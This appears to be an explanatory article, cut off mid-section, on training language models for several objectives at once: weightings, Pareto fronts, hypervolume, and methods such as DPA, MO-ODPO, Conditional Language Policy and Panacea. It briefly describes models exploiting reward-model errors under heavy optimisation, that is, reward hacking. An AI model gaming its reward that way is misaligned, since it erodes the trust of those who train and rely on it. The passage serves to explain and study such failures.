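# One model conditioned on reward weightings, or several specialists merged or mixed: coverage of the Pareto front and cost

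## What does it mean to cover a range of trade-offs between objectives?

Multi-objective alignment trains language models for several desired qualities at once, such as helpfulness, harmlessness and brevity, where more of one tends to mean less of another. Each quality on which a response receives a score is an objective. The developer of an ordinary chat model fixes one balance between the objectives during training. Multi-objective alignment aims to provide a range of balances, so that a user, or a company building a product on the model, can choose one after training.

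Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, give an example of such a choice. They sent an adjustable model the prompt "What are some animals i can hunt for fun?" and changed only the balance between harmlessness and helpfulness. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model listed animals from deer and ducks to elk, moose and bear. With equal weights, it gave a similar list and added that the user should check local laws and get the proper licences. With all the weight on harmlessness, it declined to answer. The best response depends on the user and the service, since a licensed hunter has no use for the refusal, while the operator of a homework service for children might well prefer it.

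### How training pushes a model towards an objective

Training a model towards an objective requires a score for how well each response meets it. That score usually comes from a reward model, a language model with a small extra output layer that returns one number for a prompt and a response. People compare two responses to the same prompt, and training adjusts the reward model until the gap between its two scores predicts which response they preferred. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the standard form, in which the probability that a person prefers response 1 to response 2 is 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)), where r₁ and r₂ are the two scores. For some objectives, a short program can compute the score instead, for example by checking a sum or counting words.

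Reward-based fine-tuning starts from a language model that can already follow instructions. The model writes responses to a batch of prompts, and a reward model scores them. Training then updates the language model's parameters (its learned numbers) to make high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known version.

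A reward model only approximates human judgement, and enough optimisation will exploit its mistakes. Lambert describes runs that degenerated into repeated text, sudden changes of language or strings of special characters. The KL penalty guards against this by subtracting from the reward an amount that grows as the model's output distribution drifts from that of the reference model, the model that fine-tuning started from. The penalty is largest where the tuned model favours responses that the reference model gives low probability. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that this keeps the tuned model from collapsing onto a few high-scoring responses that exploit errors in the reward model. A larger penalty coefficient, β, keeps the model closer to its starting point, while a smaller one lets it drift further towards higher reward. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations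 still use this penalty as of 2026. The penalty also gives the ideal tuned model a simple formula, which methods that mix models during generation rely on.

Developers often freeze the original network and train a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra matrices, on top of it. Karouzos and Aletras (2026), in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, write the adapted layer as W₀ + (α/r)BA, where W₀ is the frozen matrix, B and A are thin matrices with shared inner dimension r (the rank), and α is a scaling constant. A 4,096 by 4,096 W₀ holds about 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-64 adapter for it holds about half a million. Because W₀ never changes, many adapters can share one copy of the large model, which is especially useful for methods that need one adapter per objective.

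### Weightings

A weighting states how much each objective counts. It is a list of numbers w = (w₁, …, w_m), one per objective, none of them negative, that add up to 1. The weighting turns the separate rewards into a single one, the weighted sum

r_w = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_m r_m,

and fine-tuning for that weighting means making the average of r_w, less the KL penalty, as large as possible.

Karouzos and Aletras provide scores to try this on. They set an adjustable model to three weightings, asked it at each one for popular manipulation techniques in marketing, and scored each response for helpfulness and harmlessness. The last column below weights the two scores equally.

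| Weighting on helpfulness when the model wrote the response | Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Sum at (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Declines, offers ethical marketing strategies | 4.7 | 10.6 | 7.65 |
| 0.5 | Explains scarcity, warns against fake countdown timers | 5.7 | 5.8 | 5.75 |
| 1 | Explains price anchoring, with an ethical caveat | 8.0 | 7.8 | 7.90 |

The response that the model wrote for an equal weighting (middle row) scores worst of the three under that weighting. It would also score below the third response under any other weighting, because the third response has higher scores on both objectives. One result dominates another when it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Scores for a single response are noisy, and the same model did much better when averaged over the test prompts, with only one of its eleven settings dominated by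 another. Studies of these methods therefore compare averages over many prompts, though a method that does well on average can still produce an odd response to a particular prompt.

The effect of a weighting also depends on the scales of the rewards. If harmlessness scores vary by ten points between responses and helpfulness scores by one, a (0.5, 0.5) weighting favours harmlessness almost entirely. To correct for this, Karouzos and Aletras standardise each reward across a group of responses before applying the weighting. This raised their results on helpfulness and harmlessness for all four models they tested, but lowered them on some other tasks.

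### The Pareto front, and one model per weighting

Suppose a developer can obtain only three models, whose average scores for helpfulness and harmlessness are (9,2), (7,7) and (2,9). Together they make up the Pareto front, the set of achievable results in which no objective can rise without another falling. A fourth model at (6,6) would lie behind the front, because the (7,7) model scores higher on both objectives.

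A model with the highest possible weighted sum of the objectives must be on the Pareto front if every weight is positive, because any model that dominated it would have a higher sum. This argument fails at the ends of the range of weightings, where an objective with a weight of zero could improve without changing the sum.

The reverse does not hold. If we replace (7,7) with (5,5), the middle model is still undominated, yet no weighting picks it. An equal weighting, for example, gives it 5 and each of its neighbours 5.5. Lee and colleagues call the points that weighted sums can find "supported" points of the front. Missing the middle model matters less than it might seem, because a developer who tossed a coin for each prompt to choose between the two outer models would average (5.5, 5.5), which beats (5,5) on both objectives.

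The direct way to get the front is to train a separate model for each weighting, a procedure the literature usually calls MORLHF, for multi-objective RLHF. These per-weighting models are the yardstick for methods that need less compute, because each is optimised for the weighting on which it is judged. However, they may fall short of the best achievable trade-offs. *Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) points out that nobody knows the true front of a real language model, since a better algorithm, better data or a better starting point might push it further out. Experimenters can only hold the training procedure constant and compare the resulting fronts.

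The problem with training a separate model for each weighting is the number of models required. Lee and colleagues needed eleven runs to cover two objectives from (0,1) to (1,0) in steps of 0.1, which took about 102 GPU-hours in total for a seven-billion-parameter model. The same step size gives 66 weightings for three objectives and 286 for four. If every run took as many GPU-hours as theirs, four objectives would take more than 2,600 GPU-hours. Each run also adds a model or adapter to store, evaluate and serve.

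A coarser grid of weightings means training fewer models. *One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains its per-weighting baseline at just five weightings, so a user who wants (0.6, 0.4) has to use the model for a neighbouring weighting. The sources seem at first to disagree about how much that user loses. Rame and colleagues repeat a warning from earlier work that minor changes in preference can change the solution significantly, and conclude that the grid has to be fine. In *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026) prove that a model optimised for one weighting is close to optimal for nearby weightings, so a limited set of models can serve everyone.

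The three-model example shows how both can be right. At a weighting of 0.70 on helpfulness, (7,7) is best, with 7.0 against 6.9 for (9,2). At 0.73, (9,2) is best, with 7.11 against 7.0. A user at 0.73 who has to use (7,7) loses only 0.11 on the weighted sum, but the harmlessness of the best model has dropped from 7 to 2. A neighbouring model is therefore a good substitute for someone who cares about the weighted sum, but a poor one for someone who sets the weighting to get a particular behaviour. Most people are probably closer to the second case. Kim and colleagues mention a user who thinks helpfulness is three times as important as harmlessness, asks for (0.75, 0.25), and gets a model that doesn't behave as the user intended. In the three-model example, that user would get (9,2), which scores only 2 on harmlessness.

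Their guarantee also weakens with more objectives, because the upper bound on the number of models grows exponentially. However, they find that a search that trains a new model only when the existing ones fall short needs far fewer runs than the full grid.

### Pushing the front out and spreading it out

Comparing two methods means comparing two sets of points, and the usual tool for that is hypervolume. With two objectives it is the area that a method's results dominate, measured from a reference point that is worse than all of them; with three it is a volume. Take (0,0) as the reference point for the three models above. Each model dominates the rectangle between (0,0) and its own scores, and the hypervolume is the area that the rectangles cover together, counting overlaps once. Going from left to right along the helpfulness axis:

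- from 0 to 2, the covered area reaches up to 9, which gives 2 × 9 = 18;
- from 2 to 7, it reaches up to 7, which gives 5 × 7 = 35;
- from 7 to 9, it reaches up to 2, which gives 2 × 2 = 4.

The total area is 57. Without the middle model, the area has height 9 from 0 to 2 and height 2 from 2 to 9, which gives 18 + 14 = 32. The balanced model accounts for the other 25 points, so a method that does well at the two ends but badly in between scores much lower.

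According to the survey *The Hypervolume Indicator* (2020), hypervolume is among the most used measures of this kind, and only hypervolume and measures built on it always give a strictly higher score to a set of results that dominates another. Most papers report hypervolume so that larger is better, but Rame and colleagues measure the area on the far side of the front, up to an ideal point, so smaller is better.

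However, a high hypervolume can come from either better responses or a wider range of trade-offs. A single model at (7.6, 7.6) would cover 57.76, slightly more than the three models together, but would give users no choice. In *Conditional Language Policy*, Wang, Kidambi and colleagues (2024) separate the two goals that hypervolume combines: pushing the front outward, so that responses improve at every balance, and stretching it, so that changing the weighting makes a real difference to what the user gets. In one of their comparisons, on summarisation, two methods both beat a third on quality, and Wang and colleagues preferred the one of these two that produced a much wider front.

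They call the second goal steerability, meaning how far and how predictably the scores move when the weighting changes. Predictability matters because a model that gave cautious answers to users who asked for help, and helpful answers to users who asked for caution, would have the same hypervolume as one that gave each group what it asked for. Lee and colleagues therefore also report the weighted sum of scores obtained under each requested weighting, averaged over all the weightings they tried, which would reveal such a swap.

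Karouzos and Aletras measure steerability more directly. Their "span" is the distance between a method's highest and lowest average score on an objective, and a "reversal" is a step at which an objective's weighting goes up but its score goes down. One of their tasks trades off correct answers to maths problems against compliance with instructions on format, length or word use. As the weighting on correctness rose from 0 to 1 over eleven settings, their largest model's accuracy rose from 0.470 to 0.953 and its compliance fell from 0.978 to 0.745, with no reversals. A competing method, which routes each request among several trained adapters, had a wider span in accuracy (0.767 against 0.483) but a lower hypervolume, because the additional range was at the low end. A wider span is useful only if somebody would choose the additional settings.

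Three approaches try to cover the front without a training run for every weighting. One trains a single conditioned model that takes the weighting as an input. The other two train one specialist for each objective, then either average the specialists' parameters in the proportions of the weighting (parameter merging) or run the specialists side by side and combine their predictions for each next word or word fragment (decoding-time mixing). The main difference is that the conditioned model is trained on intermediate weightings, whereas the specialists are trained only at the extremes and a formula supplies the rest afterwards. Lee and colleagues, who favour the conditioned model, describe its compromises as "optimized rather than assembled".

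## How can one model learn to follow a weighting written in its prompt?

The simplest way to give a conditioned model its weighting is to write the numbers into the prompt. This requires no change to the network, and a user can adjust the balance by editing a line of text. Without special training, however, the model may not respond differently when a weight changes from 0.6 to 0.8. Training has to present the same request with different weightings and make a different response correct for each.

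In 2023 and 2024, researchers mostly taught models to follow a weighting through supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce chosen example responses. Methods from 2025 and 2026 also push the model away from responses that score badly. Directional preference alignment (DPA), from 2024, is a good starting point because its steps are easy to follow.

### Keeping the best of sixteen responses

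Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) designed DPA, presented in *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences*, because models trained for helpfulness with RLHF tend to write long responses, while many users would like the same help in fewer words.

Wang and colleagues first trained a reward model that returns ten scores for each response. They gave a copy of Mistral-7B, a seven-billion-parameter language model, an output layer for these scores and trained it to predict existing ratings of a large set of responses. People had rated some of the responses for qualities including verbosity, and GPT-4 had rated the others for qualities such as truthfulness and following instructions. All scores run from 0 to 100. For the experiments, they averaged four of the outputs into a helpfulness score and used a fifth as the verbosity score.

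DPA describes a user's preference by a vector v = (v₁, v₂) of length 1, meaning that v₁² + v₂² = 1, and ranks responses by

v₁ × helpfulness + v₂ × verbosity.

The entries of an ordinary weighting are never negative, but v₂ can be. Helpfulness and verbosity scores tend to rise together, so training for helpfulness already makes responses longer. Wang and colleagues saw no need to encourage length further, so they trained only on vectors with v₂ at or below zero.

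Suppose the model has written a long response that scores 60 for helpfulness and 50 for verbosity, and a short one that scores 50 and 20. Under v = (0.8, −0.6), the short response ranks higher, with a total of 40 − 12 = 28 against 48 − 30 = 18 for the long one. Under v = (1, 0), only helpfulness counts, so the long response ranks higher, 60 to 50. The order flips at about v = (0.95, −0.32), where v₂ is minus one third of v₁, because the long response scores 10 points higher on helpfulness and 30 points higher on verbosity.

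Such a vector is equivalent to an ordinary weighting. If brevity is 100 minus verbosity, then ranking by (0.8, −0.6) gives the same order as weighting helpfulness by 0.57 and brevity by 0.43, which are 0.8 and 0.6 divided by their sum. The training vectors run from (1, 0) to (0.71, −0.71), so they cover everything from helpfulness alone to an even split between helpfulness and brevity. They don't cover users who care more about brevity than helpfulness.

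One round of training works as follows:

1. Take a prompt and draw five vectors at random from that range.
2. Write each vector into the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before the user's message) and have the current model generate 16 responses.
3. Score the 16 responses, keep the one with the highest weighted score for that vector, and discard the other 15.
4. Fine-tune the model to reproduce the kept responses, each with its own vector in the system prompt.

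The next round uses the improved model to generate responses. Repetition helps because the best of 16 responses can only be as good as what the current model sometimes writes. After a round of fine-tuning, the model's typical response is closer to its previous best, so the next 16 are likely to include a better one. Wang and colleagues ran four rounds. To keep the model from repeating memorised responses, they split the prompts into two halves, alternated between them, and restarted fine-tuning from the same checkpoint each time.

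A model that has never seen a preference vector can't use one, so Wang and colleagues generated the first round of responses with SteerLM, an older kind of conditioned model.

In Wang's model card for the trained model, the instruction is to write a response that will "maximize weighted rating", followed by the formula with the entries of v multiplied by 100 and rounded. For example, a vector 15 degrees from pure helpfulness becomes helpfulness × 97 + verbosity × (−26).

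Wang and colleagues tested DPA by generating responses to 2,000 new prompts under ten vectors and comparing the average scores with those of three other models: the starting checkpoint, a SteerLM model, and Zephyr-β. Zephyr-β had learned from the same data by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse responses. DPA's results dominated those of all three models from the first round onwards, and each further round moved the front outwards.

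However, the reward model that picked the training responses also produced the test scores, so these results are biased towards DPA. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4-turbo judges responses to 805 prompts against reference answers, DPA still did better than SteerLM but was only competitive with the DPO model. Wang and colleagues suggest that their reward model and GPT-4-turbo have different preferences. Some of DPA's apparent lead probably came from fitting one reward model's preferences more closely. Wang and colleagues also warn that if the reward model fails to detect harmful content, DPA could train the language model to produce it.

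### Priorities and target scores

The numbers in a DPA prompt set how much each objective counts, while those in a SteerLM prompt are the scores the response should get. *SteerLM* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) proposed prompting with target scores as an alternative to RLHF, which tends to build in values that users can't control when they use the model.

NVIDIA, which developed the method, describes it in four steps. Developers first train a model on human ratings to predict attributes such as quality, helpfulness and toxicity. They then use that model to rate the responses in many other datasets. Next, they fine-tune the language model on those responses with the scores in the prompt, so that it learns to write responses that match given scores. Optionally, they sample new responses from the tuned model and fine-tune further. A user can then ask for, for example, a helpfulness of 10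 and a verbosity of 1.

Some targets are out of reach for some prompts. Wang and colleagues give the example of summarising *Romeo and Juliet* with exactly those two scores. A good summary of a five-act play in very few words may not exist, and they argue that a model given an impossible target may respond in uncontrolled ways. Priorities don't have this problem, since some response in any set has the highest weighted score.

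This argument is sound, but they didn't test it directly. They gave SteerLM targets that occurred in the training data, matching each verbosity score with the highest helpfulness score found alongside it, and SteerLM still did worse than DPA. That could be because a pair of scores that suited one prompt was impossible for another, or because SteerLM had learned from a fixed dataset while DPA learned from its own best responses.

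Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Rewards-in-Context*, kept target scores but let the user state a weighting, which a formula converts into targets. They trained Llama-2 7B in two stages. In the first, they scored every response in a dataset with one reward model per objective, wrote the scores into the prompt, and fine-tuned the model on all the responses, good and bad. Few of these responses scored well on more than one objective, so the second stage created more that did. They prompted the tuned model with the maximum score for every objective but one and a random target for that one, then fine-tuned it on the results. They discarded a response only if it fell short of a threshold on every objective, so a very helpful but careless response could stay in the training data.

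How a weighting is converted into target scores matters a good deal. The obvious formula gives each objective a target in proportion to its share, so a weighting of 0.8 sets the target 80% of the way from the lowest to the highest score in the training data. But an even weighting then sets mediocre targets for both objectives. Yang and colleagues instead assume that the achievable scores lie within some boundary, and set the targets at the point on it with the highest weighted sum. If the boundary is a quarter circle, the targets are the weighting rescaled to length 1, as in DPA's vectors. If it is a square, the best point is the corner where every score is at its maximum, whatever the weighting. They therefore modified the square version so that an objective with less than an equal share gets a proportionally lower target. The table shows the targets from the three formulas, as percentages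 of each objective's range.

| Weighting | Proportional | Quarter circle | Modified square |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 100, 0 | 100, 0 | 100, 0 |
| (0.8, 0.2) | 80, 20 | 97, 24 | 100, 40 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 50, 50 | 71, 71 | 100, 100 |

The quarter circle and the modified square performed almost identically, and both did better than the proportional formula. The objection about unreachable targets applies to the modified square, which at an even weighting sets the target at the top score on both objectives. Few if any responses could earn that, but on average the target did no visible harm. Higher targets had gone with higher scores in training, and setting higher targets still produced higher scores. The averages could still hide particular prompts, like the play summary, where the response went wrong.

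On dialogue and summarisation tasks, Yang and colleagues found that the front of their Rewards-in-Context model lay outside those of merged specialists and of models trained separately for each weighting. The result on summaries may be due as much to weak baselines as to Rewards-in-Context. The untuned Llama-2 scored well on faithfulness to the original post, but the supervised fine-tuning that the baselines received before reinforcement learning lowered that score. Yang and colleagues suspect that the baselines never fully recovered, whereas their own model could return to faithful behaviour when prompted to.

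### Learning from pairs of responses

DPA and Rewards-in-Context both fine-tune on selected responses and throw the rest away. Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, use the worse response as well. Their method, MO-ODPO, goes back to priorities in the prompt. At each training step it does the following:

1. Draw a random weighting, rounded to one decimal place, and put it in front of the prompt, for example "Helpfulness: 0.8, Harmlessness: 0.2".
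2. Generate two responses with the current model.
3. Score both with a separate reward model for each objective, and add up the scores according to the weighting.
4. Update the model to favour the response with the higher sum over the other one.

The reward models see the user's original prompt without the weighting in front of it, so the weighting cannot affect their scores. Suppose one response scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness, and another scores 0.5 and 0.8. With the weighting (0.8, 0.2), the first has the higher weighted score, 0.78 to 0.56. With (0.2, 0.8), the second does, 0.74 to 0.42. Training therefore favors a different response depending on the weighting in the prompt, which is how the model learns to follow it.

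The update in the last step minimises the DPO loss,

−log σ( β log[π(y₊)/π₀(y₊)] − β log[π(y₋)/π₀(y₋)] ),

where y₊ is the winning response and y₋ the losing one, π is the probability that the current model gives a response when the weighting is in its prompt, π₀ is the probability under the reference model, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). The loss falls as the winner becomes more probable relative to the reference model and the loser less so. The coefficient β has the same role as in the KL penalty, and Gupta and colleagues set it to 0.01.

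Ordinary DPO uses a fixed set of response pairs and tends to overfit to them. MO-ODPO is an "online" version, which means the current model generates the pairs. People usually collect preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness in separate datasets, and MO-ODPO needs only a reward model from each. Some related methods need every training response to have a score on every objective.

Gupta and colleagues tested MO-ODPO on two sizes of Google's PaLM 2, on dialogue (helpfulness against harmlessness) and on summarisation (overall quality against factual consistency with the source). They gave each method roughly the same training compute. At eleven weightings, MO-ODPO's front dominated those of Rewards-in-Context and of two methods trained with reinforcement learning, a prompted model and merged specialists. It did not dominate the front from merging specialists that were each trained on one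 objective with online DPO. Those specialists scored highest on their own objectives and gave a very wide front, but merging them produced worse trade-offs than MO-ODPO, which was trained on the intermediate weightings.

Scores from the reward models used in training can overstate a method's quality, so Gupta and colleagues also had another model, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, compare 1,000 responses. A method won a comparison only if its response was better on one quality and at least as good on the other. MO-ODPO's win rate was 3 to 15% higher than its rivals', and its lead was smallest over the prompted reinforcement-learning model.

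On summarisation, Rewards-in-Context produced a well-spread front early in training and then stopped improving. After one pass through the data, MO-ODPO's front was narrow but already had higher scores, and further training widened it. Gupta and colleagues think the plateau may come from supervised fine-tuning itself. DPA, which they did not run, is a partial counterexample because it also relies on supervised fine-tuning but kept improving over four rounds.

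MO-ODPO's steerability depends on which weightings the model sees in training. If they are poorly chosen, the model can end up with only extreme behaviours or only one kind of compromise. Gupta and colleagues also note that a weighting in the prompt guides the response but does not guarantee the outcome.

### Using the weighting as a target as well

Multi-Objective Control, the method in *One Model for All*, trains the model by reinforcement learning. The weighting determines how much each reward counts, as in MO-ODPO, and also sets a target for the rewards.

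A small game in the same paper shows why priorities might not be enough. A fisherman has 200 steps, and in each he either fishes or gathers wood, with a one-in-two chance of success. The total of fish and wood therefore averages 100 however he divides his time, and the Pareto front is a straight line. If wood has a weighting of 0.6, gathering only wood scores 60, while an even split scores 50. Gathering only wood is best for any wood weighting above 0.5, so a player who maximises the weighted sum does the same thing at 0.6 as at 0.9. In the experiment, players that learned from weighted sums alone let one objective dominate, while a single player trained with Multi-Objective Control came close to the requested proportions.

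In language models the KL penalty makes such jumps less extreme, but a model may still bunch its responses at one end. Multi-Objective Control therefore maximises

c₁ × (weighted sum of the objectives) − c₂ × max(0, gap − 0.1),

where the gap is the mean squared difference between the rewards and the weighting. The rewards first need to be on a similar scale to the weighting, so the method subtracts the running average from each one, divides by twice the standard deviation, and adds 1. A target of 1 then means an average score on that objective, 0.5 means one standard deviation below average, and 0 means two below.

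The second term therefore never sets a target above the average score, and it pulls a reward down if it is above its target. The first term pushes the model to improve, and the running average rises as the model improves. The second term could sacrifice quality on an objective with a low weighting even when keeping that quality would not hurt the other objectives. The method partly guards against this by looking, at each update, for values of c₁ and c₂ that make progress on both terms. It uses an approximation because the exact calculation would take too much compute for a large network.

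Both terms are necessary. On helpfulness and harmlessness with a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the full method had a hypervolume of 10.9 and a Kendall's tau of 0.96. Kendall's tau measures steerability here. It equals 1 when the results fall in exactly the same order as the requested weightings and is near 0 when the two are unrelated. Without the target term, the hypervolume fell to 6.3 and tau to 0.56. Without the weighted sum, they fell to 1.9 and 0.02.

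The main comparison used Llama-2 7B with a LoRA adapter and eleven training weightings.

| Method | Hypervolume, humour and helpfulness | Hypervolume, harmlessness and helpfulness | Average Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Objective Control | 14.2 | 10.2 | 1.00 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 6.7 | 9.3 | 0.85 |
| Per-weighting models | 6.8 | 9.0 | 1.00 |
| Merged specialists | 6.1 | 8.9 | 0.98 |

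The lead over the next best method is very large on humour but only about 10% on harmlessness. The five per-weighting models are also at a disadvantage, because a sparse set of points covers less area than a dense one.

*One Model for All* also reports results at weightings that the model had not seen in training. In four random sets of these weightings, Multi-Objective Control's results always came out in the requested order, while Rewards-in-Context had a tau between 0.6 and 1. This was a fairly easy test, since the training weightings ran from one extreme to the other in steps of 0.1 and every new weighting fell between two of them. With three objectives, average tau dropped to 0.66 for Multi-Objective Control and 0.33 for Rewards-in-Context, although Multi-Objective Control's hypervolume was almost twice that of Rewards-in-Context.

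All of these scores come from reward models, and the paper acknowledges that human evaluation would be stronger evidence. Some of its sample responses suggest why. For example, with harmlessness and helpfulness weighted equally, the model answered "Which superpower would you not want?" only with another question, "Which superhero would you rather be?"

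## How can one model learn to follow a weighting set in its parameters?

A model that receives the weighting in its prompt has to learn what the numbers mean. Alternatively, a formula can use the same numbers from the user to produce the network's parameters before the model reads the prompt.

The most general method of this kind is Conditional Language Policy (CLP), which Wang and colleagues developed at Google in 2024. (This is a different group from the one behind DPA.)

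### Averaging copies of the network

CLP starts by choosing some of the reference model's parameters and making one copy of them for each objective. The remaining parameters stay as a single shared set. For a weighting w, the copied part of the network becomes

θ(w) = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + … + w_mθ_m,

where θᵢ is the copy for objective i. For example, if a parameter equals 1.5 in the helpfulness copy and 1.0 in the harmlessness copy, the model uses 1.4 at a weighting of (0.8, 0.2).

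The copies are identical at the start, so at first the weighting makes no difference. A training step then does the following:

1. Draw a batch of prompts and a random weighting.
2. Average the copies according to that weighting, which gives an ordinary language model.
3. Generate responses with this model.
4. Score the responses on every objective, combine the scores using the same weighting, and subtract the KL penalty.
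5. Update the shared parameters and all the copies together, to make high-scoring responses more probable.

In step 5, each copy receives the update an ordinary model would get, multiplied by the weight on its objective, so the copies come to differ. Suppose a parameter equals 1 in both copies, and raising it makes responses more helpful while lowering it makes them more harmless. A step at (0.8, 0.2) that would raise an ordinary parameter by 0.1 raises the helpfulness copy to 1.08 and the harmlessness copy to 1.02. If a step at (0.2, 0.8) would then lower an ordinary parameter by 0.1, the copies move to 1.06 and 0.94. After these two steps, the model uses 1.036 at the first weighting and 0.964 at the second, and the gap widens as training continues.

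Using the same weighting in steps 2 and 4 matters. Karouzos and Aletras (2026) mix one adapter per objective in a similar way. When they fixed either the mixture or the reward weighting during training, the span in helpfulness fell from 1.93 to less than 0.14.

Parameter merging uses the same averaging formula as CLP but differs in training. If CLP drew only weightings that put everything on one objective, each copy would be updated only when its own objective was in use, because a copy with zero weight gets no update. With all parameters copied, the result would be a set of specialists. Full CLP is therefore parameter merging with the weightings in between trained as well. Wang and colleagues expect this to matter most where the best compromise is a response that no specialist would give, and they construct a small example of such a case.

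CLP can also make the strength of the KL penalty adjustable after training. Wang and colleagues write the training score as (1 − α) × reward − α × KL penalty. They blend the averaged copies with the reference model's own parameters, giving the reference model a share of

b = (α − α_min) / (α(1 − α_min)),

where α_min is the smallest penalty that the model trains on. At α_min the share is 0, and at α = 1 the formula returns the reference model. The share rises quickly at first. If α_min is 0.01, a penalty of 0.02 already takes the model halfway back to the reference. In a test with one fixed reward and a varying penalty, CLP moved smoothly between the two ends, about as well as a method that runs two models side by side.

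### How much of the network to copy

Full CLP copies the whole model for each objective, so three objectives need three models' worth of storage. Wang and colleagues also tried two versions that copy less of the model. Attention-only CLP copies the attention layers, which determine how much each token draws on the others. Final-layer CLP copies only the last layer, which turns the network's internal state into a score for each possible next token.

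In the three-objective experiments, the attention-only version needed 20% of the full version's extra memory. For their largest news-summary model, Wang and colleagues copied only the attention parameters of the first 12 layers, about a fifth of the network's parameters. At that rate, three objectives require two extra copies of that fifth, so total storage is 1.4 times that of one model.

Final-layer CLP adds even fewer parameters and has some theoretical support, because averaging next-token scores is the right way to combine ideal specialists. In practice, it was barely steerable, probably because all weightings share the same internal state before the last layer, which leaves that layer little room to produce a different response.

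### CLP against merging and prompting

Wang and colleagues ran most of their tests on XSum, a set of news articles with very short summaries. The main model was a T5 (an older family of Google language models) with 220 million parameters. The three objectives were:

- ROUGE, a formula for word overlap with a human-written summary;
- entailment, a reward model's estimate of whether the article supports the summary;
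- quality, from a reward model trained on human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts.

ROUGE and the quality reward tend to favour long, descriptive summaries, while the entailment reward favours concise ones. Summaries of one article suggest why. The article is about a radio presenter called Cash, who recalls meeting a colleague called Kenny Everett. With most of the weight on entailment, full CLP wrote that a radio DJ had marked the 50th anniversary of his first broadcast, which is vague but correct. With most of the weight on ROUGE, it gave more detail but called him "Kenny Cash". Final-layer CLP wrote the same sentence, with the wrong name, at all three weightings.

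With two objectives, full and attention-only CLP both produced wide, evenly spaced fronts that largely dominated the front of merged specialists. A prompted model trained on the same random weightings also mostly dominated the merged specialists, but its results bunched together. Wang and colleagues had tried to improve the prompting, for instance by writing each number five times in a row, because the model responded better to repeated numbers.

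In a comparison at 13 weightings of three objectives, merged specialists did best only at the three extremes, where merging returns the specialist for that objective. Full CLP did best at every weighting in between, and attention-only CLP was close behind. All methods had the same total number of training steps, so each specialist got 10,000 steps and CLP got 30,000. This is a fair comparison at equal compute, but it doesn't show how well merging would do with fully trained specialists.

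Prompting improved with more training and with larger models. Full and attention-only CLP were steerable after 10,000 steps, while the prompted model took about 60,000 and still had a narrower front at 90,000. The prompted model's results for entailment against quality collapsed to a single point on a T5 with 60 million parameters, but spread out much more at 770 million. Adding the weighting to the prompt of a full CLP model helped slightly on one pair of objectives and made little difference on the other.

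To check that higher reward scores meant better summaries, Wang and colleagues had Gemini 1.0 Ultra judge the 770-million-parameter models on 2,000 articles. For each article, Gemini picked the more concise of two summaries written at a weighting of (0.8, 0.2), which favours entailment, and then the better and more comprehensive of two written at (0.2, 0.8), which favours quality. It saw each pair in both orders to cancel out position bias. A method won an article if it won one comparison and at least drew the other. The table gives each CLP version's lead in win rate, in percentage points.

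| CLP version | Lead over merged specialists | Lead over prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 4.9 | 11.6 |
| Attention-only | 9.5 | 16.5 |
| Final-layer | −3.1 | about even |

Full CLP's lead over merging is modest. Attention-only CLP did better than full CLP despite having fewer adjustable parameters, and Wang and colleagues don't explain why. One possible reason is that every training step updates shared parameters at full strength, while each copy receives only its share of the update. The test measures steerability more than how good the compromises are, because Gemini judged each summary only on the attribute its weighting favoured.

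Wang and colleagues repeated the reward-model comparison on Reddit posts with a three-billion-parameter T5 and found much the same pattern under each of three ways of sampling the training weightings. All of these models are small by 2026 standards and were tested only on summarisation. The trend with model size suggests that the weak response to prompting was partly due to the models' small size.

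### Weightings as singular values

Copying whole layers adds many parameters when there are many objectives. *Panacea* (Zhong, Ma and colleagues, 2024) attaches each objective to just two vectors per matrix in the network.

Panacea starts from a frozen model and a LoRA adapter, but writes the adapter as a sum of simple pieces. Each piece has the form σuvᵀ, where u and v are vectors and σ is a number. The piece measures how strongly the layer's input points in the direction v and adds a matching amount of u to the output. The number σ, called a singular value, sets the strength of the effect. The adapted matrix is

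W(w) = W₀ + (σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + … + σ₈u₈v₈ᵀ) + s(w₁a₁b₁ᵀ + … + w_m a_m b_mᵀ).

The eight pieces in the first bracket are the same for every weighting, and their strengths are learned in training. Each piece in the second bracket belongs to one objective, and the weighting sets its strength. A user changes the balance by changing m numbers, which apply in every layer.

For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, each piece has 8,192 numbers. With two objectives, Panacea needs ten pieces, or about 82,000 numbers, while CLP would need 16.8 million for each copy of the matrix. Panacea can still be written as an average of copies, as in CLP. If copy i is the frozen matrix plus the eight common pieces plus s aᵢbᵢᵀ, averaging the copies with weights that add up to 1 gives exactly the formula above. Wang and colleagues therefore describe Panacea as an instance of CLP.

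Each matrix has its own learned scale, s. The first eight singular values usually ended up between 0.01 and 0.00001, so an unscaled weight of 0.5 would dominate them. Zhong and colleagues tried fixed values of s from 1 down to 0.00001, and all gave much worse fronts than the learned scales.

They also found that adapting only the attention layers, only the other main layers, or only the first ten layers worked about as well as adapting the whole network. Adapting only the last ten layers did worse. Like the failure of final-layer CLP, this suggests that a weighting needs to take effect early in the network to change what the model writes.

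### How Panacea trains

At each training step, Panacea draws a random weighting, inserts it into all the matrices, and updates the adapter to perform better under that weighting. Zhong and colleagues draw the extreme weightings, such as (1, 0) and (0, 1), with extra probability so that each objective's pair of vectors specializes in that objective.

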